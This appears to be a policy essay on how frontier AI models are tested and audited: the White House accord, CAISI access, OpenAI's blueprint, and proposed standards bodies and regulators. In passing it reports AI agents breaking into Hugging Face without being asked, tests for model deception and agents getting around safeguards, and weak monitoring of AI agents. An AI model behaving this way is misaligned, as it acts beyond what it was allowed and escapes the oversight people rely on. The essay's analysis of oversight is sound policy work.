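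Delays to a report matter most around a model's release. A report that appears three months after a model goes on sale may help with the next model, but customers will already be using the first. OpenAI has a right to request a delay but not to impose one, though an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree.

Redactions create a different problem, because the public may see an assessor's conclusion without the evidence for it. On 20 October, within days of Anthropic's announcement, METR published a review of a section of Anthropic's risk report. It wrote that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This correction was useful, but readers could not check it against the withheld examples.

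Some of this work may not be an audit against a standard, but the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". Anthropic might therefore argue that METR is already its outside evaluator, while another signatory could hire an accounting firm to review paperwork.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

That looseness is the main complaint about the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and a customer or regulator would have trouble telling the assessments apart. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain business if companies had to use accredited assessors, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

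An audit can mislead even if nobody lies. Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, runs the tests and issues a favourable report. Customers may then read the report as approval of the whole system. If the evaluator also helped to design the controls, it has a reason not to find fault with them.

Payment adds to the pressure on auditors, especially in such a small market. Only six companies signed the accord, so an audit firm that displeases one of them could lose a sixth of the customers the accord created. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for government-set hazard levels, argues more broadly that developers "police their own safety" and that outside researchers usually get involved only after something has gone wrong.

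Companies choose and pay their auditors in other industries too, as defenders of the accord can point out. Every company on an American stock exchange pays the accountants who check its books. But after the Enron scandal, Congress regulated that relationship through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of independent directors must choose the auditor, the auditor may not sell the same client certain kinds of consulting, and a separate board inspects the audit firms. The accord also has a committee of independent directors, but Mascellino's summary doesn't mention any power to choose the auditor, and no outside body inspects the auditor's work.

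At least one AI auditor, Schellman, is accredited. Desai also describes a new service from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's controls over data and security, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This is very different from judging whether a developer could contain a model that tries to escape its test environment. Desai thinks the work needs skills in both model testing and auditing, but people who can test models often have no training in auditing a company's controls, and auditors often don't understand models.

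SAFA's planned qualifications for auditors would fill part of this gap, but they would also give three of the companies under audit a large say in who is fit to audit them. If Barnes, the head of METR, became an adviser, she could help set the qualifications for work that METR does at two of SAFA's three founders. SAFA could reduce the problem by having advisers step aside from such decisions, or by giving people from outside the industry a majority on whichever committee sets the qualifications.

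METR's published work is the best reply to the critics so far. In an October review, METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and two days later it reported gaps in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. So an assessor can criticise a company in public even when it depends on that company for access. But METR is a nonprofit with a reputation for independence to protect, and a commercial firm hired in a hurry to meet the 31 December deadline may behave differently. Neither company has yet had to decide whether to keep an assessor whose report lost it a large contract or delayed a major release.

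State law could keep large developers from dropping audits when they become inconvenient. Illinois requires these companies to be audited every year, though they still hire the auditor.

The signatories could meet several of Desai's demands without waiting for SAFA or Congress. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods, submit to independent quality review and state what they left out. When the six companies hire their auditors this month, they could publish each auditor's name, the scope of its work and any other business it does with the company hiring it.

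## The case for keeping government access separate

Supporters of separation think government testers should find out what a model can do, warn the people who need to know, and leave others to judge whether the company has met a standard. OpenAI has published the most detailed version of this idea, although its proposal would separate the two jobs more than the institutions that do them.

### OpenAI's line between evaluation and approval

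OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in early June just after Trump signed the June order, sets out a blueprint for federal law. The blueprint goes further than the order in one way, by making testing compulsory. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI would measure each model's abilities, check how well its safeguards work, and assess the risk of the finished product. It could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments".

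The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI recommended that a company block certain questions about viruses and the company refused, it could still release the model immediately, but the public would learn what CAISI had found and how the company had responded.

CAISI would also work to a deadline set by law. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI left Congress to set the number of days.

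The blueprint lists audits separately, among the duties of companies. Every year, a large developer would hire an independent third party to check whether it had complied with the law and followed its own safety framework. Private assessors would also periodically examine matters that pre-release tests could miss, such as how a company uses its most capable models internally and how well it protects them from theft. Six weeks later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the same division in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). He listed federal testing as one element of a national framework and put independent audits in another, with incident reporting and security rules.

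However, OpenAI's blueprint would give the government a role in standards. CAISI would write the standards for the private technical assessments and certify the organisations that carry them out. The same agency would then test models and decide who is fit to assess the companies that make them. If SAFA opened without government oversight, the result would be closer to a stricter separation, in which officials only test and the industry writes its own rules.

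### What other developers have proposed

The heads of OpenAI's two closest rivals have argued for different arrangements, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a release from its first day, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body, under federal supervision, that would also review models before release. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of xAI praised Hassabis's plan.

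It is hard to treat OpenAI as a firm opponent of combining tests with standards. In a proposal that Lehane quotes, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum in which one body would set "accepted standards" and analyse models' capabilities and risks. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who called Hassabis's plan "excellent", wrote that third parties should test AI systems and use the tests to develop standards. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta publicly opposed a public-private regulator, but that doesn't establish his view on whether testing and auditing belong together.

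The companies' practices imply more separation than their leaders propose. Anthropic and OpenAI share models with CAISI under one set of agreements and let METR's staff in under another. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a private programme with its own protocols for conflicts of interest, publication, disputes and attestation. These arrangements don't commit either company to separation as a principle. Two contracts may have been easier to sign than one that satisfied both a government agency and a nonprofit.

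### Secrets that only governments hold

OpenAI's main stated reason for government testing is that no company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons, and secure computers. Suppose a model explains how to make a nerve agent. To judge how much the explanation would help, a tester may need to know which step real weapons programmes failed at, and publishing a test about that step would reveal the secret. Lehane argues on the same grounds that states shouldn't carry out highly technical reviews that federal experts with access to classified systems can do better.

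Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, critiqued the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which has the same title as the blueprint. Khan accepts that the government has these assets but doubts that CAISI can make much use of them yet. CAISI's staff need clearances, and agencies outside the Commerce Department need a way to supply secret material for a Commerce Department test. In June, Khan wrote that such arrangements didn't exist "in usable form". That may be too harsh, since CAISI's agreements already supported classified testing. But NIST hasn't shown how often secret material has changed a test's result.

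Even if CAISI gets all the secrets it needs, this argument supports having officials run some of the tests. It doesn't explain why the same officials shouldn't also write standards or carry out audits, and Khan suggests that they might. With only about five frontier developers, government staff could assess the companies directly, which could be quicker than building a new profession of private assessors and would avoid relying on auditors paid by the companies.

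The argument is strongest for weapons and hacking, where intelligence agencies have special knowledge. They have no such knowledge of whether a company's directors read its safety reports, which an ordinary auditor can check by asking for the board minutes.

### Time to fix things

Officials also need to know what to protect. A body that certifies products assesses whether a model is good enough to sell, but people who defend a hospital's network need to know which flaws to fix first. They need to know this even if the company never sells the model, because a rival's model may soon have the same capabilities.

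OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a sequel about cybersecurity, makes this argument by describing a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. On 27 August, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Some of them sell tools that hospitals worried about attacks would buy, so they gain from urgency. But AI agents had already broken into Hugging Face the month before, although nobody had asked them to.

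An agency with the power to block a release could also warn hospitals, so the need for warning isn't enough reason to deny testers that power. I think the best practical reason is that a veto might make companies less open. If a bad result could block its launch, a company's managers would have a reason to offer CAISI a shorter visit, or a more cautious version of the model than the one their own staff use. This reason is weaker under OpenAI's plan than under the current voluntary one, because Congress could specify in law what access a developer must give.

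### A model that finds flaws in power-grid software

A hypothetical case illustrates the division of labour. A company gives CAISI an unreleased model on 1 October, with its safeguards reduced, and plans to start selling it on 15 November. Testers run the model inside a copy of an electricity company's network. Within three hours, the model finds a flaw in a program that 60 utilities use to control their circuit breakers and writes code that would let an outsider open them. The company's previous model spent two days on the same test and failed.

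The testers would therefore notice a new and dangerous ability. Colleagues from the NSA might tell them something no private laboratory could know, such as that foreign hackers are already inside a dozen of those utilities' networks. CISA could then warn the program's maker and the utilities in private. Utilities can't patch such software quickly, because a bad update might cut off the power, so six weeks' notice would help them a great deal.

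Officials couldn't use section 3 of the June order to hold the model back until the utilities had finished. They would also be unlikely to learn that the company's engineers had discovered the flaw in August and that a manager had told them to keep quiet.

Meanwhile, an outside auditor hired under the September accord spends October checking the company's controls. It might find that the company skipped a cyber test its own policy requires, that nobody reads the monitoring alerts at weekends, or that 40 contractors can download the model's weights. If it interviewed the engineers, it might hear about the manager. It could report all of this to the board committee and perhaps publish a summary. But if it found the flaw itself, a confidentiality agreement would probably prevent it from warning the utilities, and it wouldn't know about the foreign hackers. It also couldn't stop the release unless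 the company had agreed to that in advance.

Having two groups that don't talk to each other has a drawback. Suppose CAISI also tests the public version and finds that its safeguards refuse 19 out of 20 requests for help attacking the grid. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The auditor knows that nobody would see those attempts on a Saturday. Either fact is worrying, but someone who knew both would be much more likely to insist on a repair before 15 November.

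The company could fix most of this by giving each group the other's report. That would be harder if CAISI's report were classified and the auditor had no clearance, but officials could still write an unclassified version. People who favour separation would lose very little by accepting a duty to share findings this way.

### Who hears about a finding

Officials can limit a dangerous finding to people with clearances and a need to know. That is harder with standards and audits, because companies need to read the standard and customers want to know who met it. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't give this as a reason for separation, and it would have developers publish CAISI's findings. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since acted on the idea.

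In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted officials closely about "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies are hurrying to move their own systems to those standards.

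The government acted on the information before the companies publicly discussed these weaknesses. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agency also told them to find and remove several encryption methods not approved for government use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but wouldn't name the algorithms.

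Anthropic had handled less dangerous results differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an attack on the HAWK signature scheme and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could publish the details with little risk. The December findings concerned encryption that people rely on now, so it makes sense to treat them differently, which is easier for a company that already knows whom to call in the government.

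This wasn't early access, though. The companies' researchers ran the tests and gave officials their findings. The joint statement doesn't mention giving the government the models, and without them officials can't look for other weaknesses that the company missed or chose not to report. The episode is good evidence for a private channel between developers and security agencies, but it doesn't show whether CAISI or the NSA would have found the weaknesses themselves.

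Limiting the information also confused the people who didn't receive it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which made it easy to confuse the two. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. By the Saturday, a US official was assuring reporters that "Bank accounts are not being drained." Explaining earlier what the weaknesses did and didn't threaten might have prevented some of this without helping an attacker.

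Even the officials in charge don't always keep the two channels apart. Caputo and colleagues quote Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton as saying it was critical for the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". But Mascellino's summary of the accord mentions no duty to tell the government about newly found flaws.

### Testing before the standards exist

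The US government would have missed early access to more than two years of models if it had waited for agreed standards. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first testing agreements in August 2024. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, was still proposing "a starting point" for shared safety standards.

OpenAI's documents only imply this argument. In July, Lehane called it understandable that models were going through tests before the federal framework was complete, but concluded that developers needed "a consistent and repeatable approach". A company can't easily plan a launch if testers ask for a week with one model and a month with the next.

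Officials can start testing quickly if they are free to improvise, but once they have to repeat the same procedure for every company, they need something very like a standard. The people who have run the tests are obvious candidates to write it. So the lack of standards was a good reason to begin with separate testing in 2024, but it becomes a weaker reason as the testers learn what works.

Reliable tests for some risks may take a long time to develop. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure how much a model is speeding up AI research, or how likely people are to lose control of it. CAISI can experiment with tests for these risks now, but an auditor who had to use them to certify a company would be relying on guesswork.

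### Test results that people mistake for approval

Testers can report more freely if nobody treats their report as permission to release the model. They can write that they found nothing alarming in two weeks without vouching for the model. OpenAI gives a slightly different reason in its blueprint, where it says it wants developers to remain responsible for their release decisions and prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper". Keeping access separate would make it harder for a developer to tell a court that the government had approved its model if that model later helped someone attack a bank.

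People tend to assume that a safety evaluation is something a system passes or fails. OpenAI also proposed that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not "undergone" a recognised safety evaluation. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) described this as a bar on systems that had not "passed" one, but under the blueprint CAISI would have no power to fail anybody. If trained journalists can confuse the two words within two days, buyers probably will too, and software companies that sell to the government will have every reason to advertise the evaluation as a seal of quality.

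Officials can also blur the line between government access and industry safety standards. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval for each customer.

CAISI could reduce the confusion by publishing what it tested, which version it used, how long it had and what it found, without giving an overall grade. Careful readers would then see how little a short test can rule out. Companies could still advertise their models as "evaluated by the US government".

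### One standard, many countries

A company that sells its models in the United States, France and Japan would like to follow one set of safety rules. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards that complement each other, along with common measurements and ways of reporting incidents. This can serve as a reason to keep government testing separate, though OpenAI doesn't present it as one.

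Sharing an unreleased model with its safeguards removed is risky because every extra group of testers is another chance for it to leak or for a foreign intelligence service to use it. Any number of countries can share a written standard without that risk, so Japan could adopt the same audit rules as the United States without expecting the same access to American models. If audits depended on classified American tests, Japanese officials would have to trust results they couldn't see.

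In practice, access is not purely national. Britain's AISI tests American models before release, and British officials heard about the December cryptography findings through their American partners. Altman's proposed forum would deliberately link access to standards by giving countries and companies the technology if they took part and followed the rules. Keeping the two separate makes a standard easier to spread, but it also removes one reason for other countries to adopt it.

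### Who benefits from separation

OpenAI has an obvious interest in a tester that can't block its products from release. Khan says the evaluation is where "mandatory" moves close to "advisory", and compares CAISI to a well-funded red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a duty of disclosure. The deadline makes this worse, because CAISI would be most likely to miss it when several powerful models arrived at once, and those models would then go on sale without a finished evaluation. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

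Two analysts who spoke to CSO Online disagreed about how much the plan would achieve. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research called it "an evidence-producing regime rather than an accountability-producing one". Gogia also warned that large developers would help set thresholds and audit templates that smaller competitors would have to follow, and called this "a moat dressed as maturity". Shreeya Deshpande of Everest Group saw "a credible middle path between voluntary commitments and licensing", provided CAISI had the technical ability and somebody enforced the rules.

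OpenAI would also benefit because the blueprint asks Congress to override state laws that cover the same risks, presumably including Illinois's compulsory audits. OpenAI wants this to happen once the federal system is in place, but Khan worries that Congress would override the state laws first because that is easier. An existing requirement for companies to hire auditors could then end years before a federal one replaced it.

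Evidence from other industries gives some support to the critics. In a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) drew on seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care to compare four ways of making AI developers more secure. They rated self-regulation with voluntary government help low on both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that companies would comply. They rated industry-led certification medium-low on both measures. Government-enforced standards rated high on both, but they expected these to burden companies the most.

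These ratings are the researchers' judgements of how well companies protect their models from theft and misuse. They don't show that early access is a poor way to discover what a model can do. But a company shouldn't be able to cite its CAISI agreement as evidence that it protects its model weights.

OpenAI can fairly reply that its blueprint would bind companies in many other ways. Developers would have to submit to tests, publish the results, hire auditors every year and report serious incidents. They would face enforceable consequences if they didn't, and could still be liable for severe harm. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and the release of its model, and thinks disclosure and liability would be workable for most of the risks in the blueprint.

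Khan makes an exception for catastrophes. If a company ignored CAISI's warning and its model helped someone start an epidemic, a court could order compensation, but only after people had died. Separation looks reasonable for a model that might help burglars break into a bank, but much less so for one that might help start an epidemic.

The charge of self-interest fits the arrangements of December 2026 better than it fits the blueprint. As far as outsiders can tell, a company that turned down both the August framework and an outside audit under the accord would face no federal penalty for either. OpenAI has proposed making both kinds of scrutiny compulsory, but for now the companies benefit from both being voluntary.

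## The case for one standards body that also tests models

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants the United States to set up an industry-funded, federally supervised body that would both write and run the tests for frontier models. He proposed this on 14 July 2026 in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

In April, Mark Thomas proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI, and Google adopted that structure in June under the name "FARO", as Thomas (2026) recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

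### What the body would do

The body would pick benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Models below the thresholds, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Developers would share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. That is the same maximum as in the June order, but besides hacking, the body would test for biological threats, signs of deception, and attempts by AI agents to get around their safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the National Labs in areas that touch national security, so officials would still take part in tests that depend on secrets.

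Developers would share their models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis thinks this requirement could follow quickly, but he doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. If the body made that decision, it would be deciding whether to increase its own power.

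Hassabis also proposes duties for the body that have little to do with testing. It would encourage developers to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, protect their systems and pay for enough safety research. If the situation became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies.

### Why combine the jobs

Hassabis's design suggests several reasons for having one body set standards and test models, though he doesn't argue directly against splitting the two. Tests of AI models quickly stop being useful because models improve and test questions leak into training data. He would update the tests about every three months at first, and eventually have the body's own staff write "held-out" tests that developers never see. People who run a test every month notice when every model has started to pass it. If a separate committee wrote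 the tests, the testers would have to persuade it to change them, and more people would see the secret questions.

A single tester could also treat companies alike. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a rival's model got three weeks, a finding of nothing alarming would carry different weight for each company. However, a flaw in a shared test would affect every company's results, and the people best placed to notice the flaw would be those who wrote the test.

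Companies also wanted a predictable process. Officials had intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay particular models. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, the administration took up the idea of a regulator after Silicon Valley leaders complained that these interventions were ad hoc.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, gives another reason to connect tests with rules, though she wasn't arguing for this particular body. She told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can find a model's faults but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These tools include measurement standards, a duty to fix what testers find, and a clear division of responsibilities. A body that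 both sets standards and tests models could supply most of them, but only once participation was compulsory.

### The model he borrows

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation that SAFA's founders also took as their model, is a private nonprofit funded by more than 3,000 member firms. Besides making rules, it licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it, approves most changes to its rules and can overturn its penalties.

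FINRA's rules have force because a federal statute, the Securities Exchange Act, requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association. FINRA is the only such association for most brokers, so a firm it expels usually has to close. Members must also hand over records when FINRA investigates them, and FINRA can suspend or expel those that refuse.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal |
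|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly the industry |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives; no stated majority |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Federal, but he names no agency |
| Must firms take part? | Yes, by statute | Not at first; later, to deploy a frontier model in the US |
| Power to demand records | Yes | None stated |
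| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails |
| Approves new products | Rarely | Yes; this would become its main power |

The last row is the biggest mismatch. TNW's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, points out that FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products, whereas the AI body would exist mainly to review models before release. FINRA decides whether a new firm may join and inspects firms afterwards. An AI body modeled more closely on FINRA would therefore examine how developers keep records, whom they employ, and whether they follow their own procedures. FINRA is a better precedent for the audits in the September accord than for CAISI's tests.

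The administration's version would have reported to the SEC, which has no particular expertise in judging whether a model can design a pathogen. Claims Journal adds that it was unclear what tests the plan called for, who would pay, or what the SEC would do.

### Money and incumbents

Many of the objections start with the funding. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, and Duffy compare it to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They think a body like FINRA could work but doubt that a public majority on the board is enough to keep it independent, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest too.

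A bond issuer that disliked one rating agency's opinion could try another. A single standards and testing body would avoid this problem because developers would have no other tester to turn to. But while access remained voluntary, a developer could still threaten to withhold its models or funding.

Nguyen and colleagues would go further and split the work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the rules that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but they don't say where the outside money would come from. It would also lose some of the speed Hassabis gains by having the same people write and run the tests.

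Smaller competitors worry about who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams needed for a complicated certification process.

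Hassabis's answer to Gomez's complaint is to exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups the cost of the tests. This doesn't settle the complaint, because the exemption would end just when a start-up's model became good enough to compete with Google's. Large customers might also insist on a certified model, and exempt companies would then lose sales.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has a different complaint, calling the plan "a DMV for AI" after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Whether developers would have to queue depends on staffing. If five developers each released eight frontier models a year and each review took the full 30 days, the body would have an average of about 3.3 reviews under way at once (40 × 30 ÷ 365). A well-funded body could handle that, but releases tend to come in bunches, so it would need enough people and computers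 for a month with eight or nine reviews.

### Access and secrets

An independent tester can still have very little access to models. Hassabis would eventually require developers to provide access in order to enter the US market, but during the voluntary period the body he proposes would depend on their goodwill, as CAISI does. Nguyen and colleagues would put several years of funding and access into one agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw one or the other. The agreement would also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases, which a rule about deployment might miss.

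FINRA's example offers little guidance on handling secrets. Its inspectors look at trading records, and as Nguyen and colleagues observe, no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security asset. An AI tester would produce such assets regularly. It would also have early access to every leading company's models, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

The proposal has three levels of disclosure: unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A small group of cleared intelligence staff would use what they know about threats to improve the tests, but would not write them. The body would have to agree on these arrangements with the government before its first dangerous finding. Otherwise, officials might classify far more than they need to, or the body might avoid the most sensitive tests.

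### Open models

Hassabis says his framework could apply to any frontier model, open or closed, from any country. That is broader than the August framework, which reportedly exempts open-weight models. Including open models also answers the objection that a safety regime makes little sense if it leaves out models anyone can download.

Developers of open models could still be shut out of the US market. Hassabis expects developers to repair serious flaws found after release, which they can't do for weights that people have already downloaded. Testers would therefore have good reason to demand more from an open model before release, and its developer might see this as rivals using safety to remove a free competitor. Seats on the board would let open-source representatives argue about how strict the requirements should be, but the other members could outvote them if they held only a few seats.

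Enforcement would be difficult too. If a Chinese developer posted its weights online without submitting them, the body couldn't stop Americans from downloading them. A law could forbid American cloud companies to host the model, which would limit its commercial use but would do little to stop a criminal with enough chips to run it.

### Giving public power to a private body

Some critics on the American right want to abolish self-regulatory organisations. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the Examiner published a piece a year earlier calling them an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The 2026 article still supports one for AI, partly because AI moves faster than federal rulemaking.

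The constitutional objection is that Congress can't hand government power to unaccountable private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission set them. Private bodies can therefore do much regulatory work if a government agency keeps real control.

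*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* tested how much control the SEC needs over FINRA. FINRA tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage in Utah, through a fast-track process that could have let the expulsion take effect before the SEC reviewed it. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that expulsion before SEC review was unconstitutional. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but let FINRA's hearing go ahead. One judge would have gone further against FINRA. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

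The *Alpine* ruling was preliminary and concerned one kind of penalty, so it did not affect most of FINRA's work. But that penalty is the one most like a refusal to let a company release its model. The ruling would hardly matter while the AI tests were voluntary, because a developer could ignore the result. If models had to pass before release, a federal agency would probably need to review a failing result before it could block one.

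That creates a problem FINRA doesn't have. A broker can stay in business while the SEC considers its case, usually without much danger to the public. If a developer could release its model during the review, failing the test wouldn't prevent the release. If the developer had to wait, a private body would be keeping a product off the market without a government decision. Congress could solve this by treating the body's result as a recommendation and giving an agency, say, ten days to accept or reject it. The agency would then need staff who understood the tests, which would make it close to the federal regulator that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants.

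### How the White House version stalled

The plan moved quickly at first. Within days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version of it and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing that version. Trump had not yet seen it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis called what he was hearing from the administration "very positive" and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

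In mid-August, officials presented the plan to Trump and, separately, to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026). Trump and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta then discussed it by phone in the week of 17 August. TNW, citing Politico's sources, gives conflicting accounts of the call. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person said Trump placed the call, and Zuckerberg didn't ask him to change his position but wanted any appointees to share Trump's light-touch approach. In an essay that month, Zuckerberg argued that delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China.

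Sacks proposed an alternative modelled on the Motion Picture Association, which runs the voluntary US film ratings. He argued that the film industry's standards had prevented more intrusive government action. He also said that Elon Musk supported this approach, although Musk had praised Hassabis's plan in July. By mid-September Musk was proposing a different plan, in which leading American and Chinese companies would test one another's models.

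Officials drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, according to two people who had seen it and described it to The Information for *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft went no further. Public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia and a lack of support inside the administration may both have contributed, but the August call can't be the whole explanation, since TNW still described the plan as under consideration on 4 September. Trump's own doubts probably mattered at least as much, and by mid-September he was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

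In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argued for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic continued with SAFA on their own.

Trump chose the accord, and its origins help explain why it has no testing body. Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before the signing, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026).

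## The case for a regulator that can stop a release

If CAISI found that an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer could still release it. Under Hassabis's proposal, failing a test could eventually keep a model out of the US market, but an industry-funded body would run the test. Others want the government itself to have the power to block a release.

Supporters of a regulator that can stop a release argue that outside scrutiny changes a company's behaviour only when somebody can punish the company. Anthropic has compared METR's embedded staff to bank examiners. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't fine Anthropic.

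Karpf was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a September essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In a longer reply, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf and Amodei agree on more than that reply suggests, since Amodei had asked for government power over releases three months earlier.

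### Amodei's aviation regulator

Amodei made that request on 10 June 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, according to Khan's critique for the Institute for Security and Technology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described his ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

Anthropic used to campaign for laws that only required companies to disclose what they were doing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so strict rules might have burdened companies without making anyone safer. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was very good at hacking, convinced him that the risks had arrived. He now compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, as the Federal Aviation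 Administration (FAA) can.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would therefore be exempt. Covered companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

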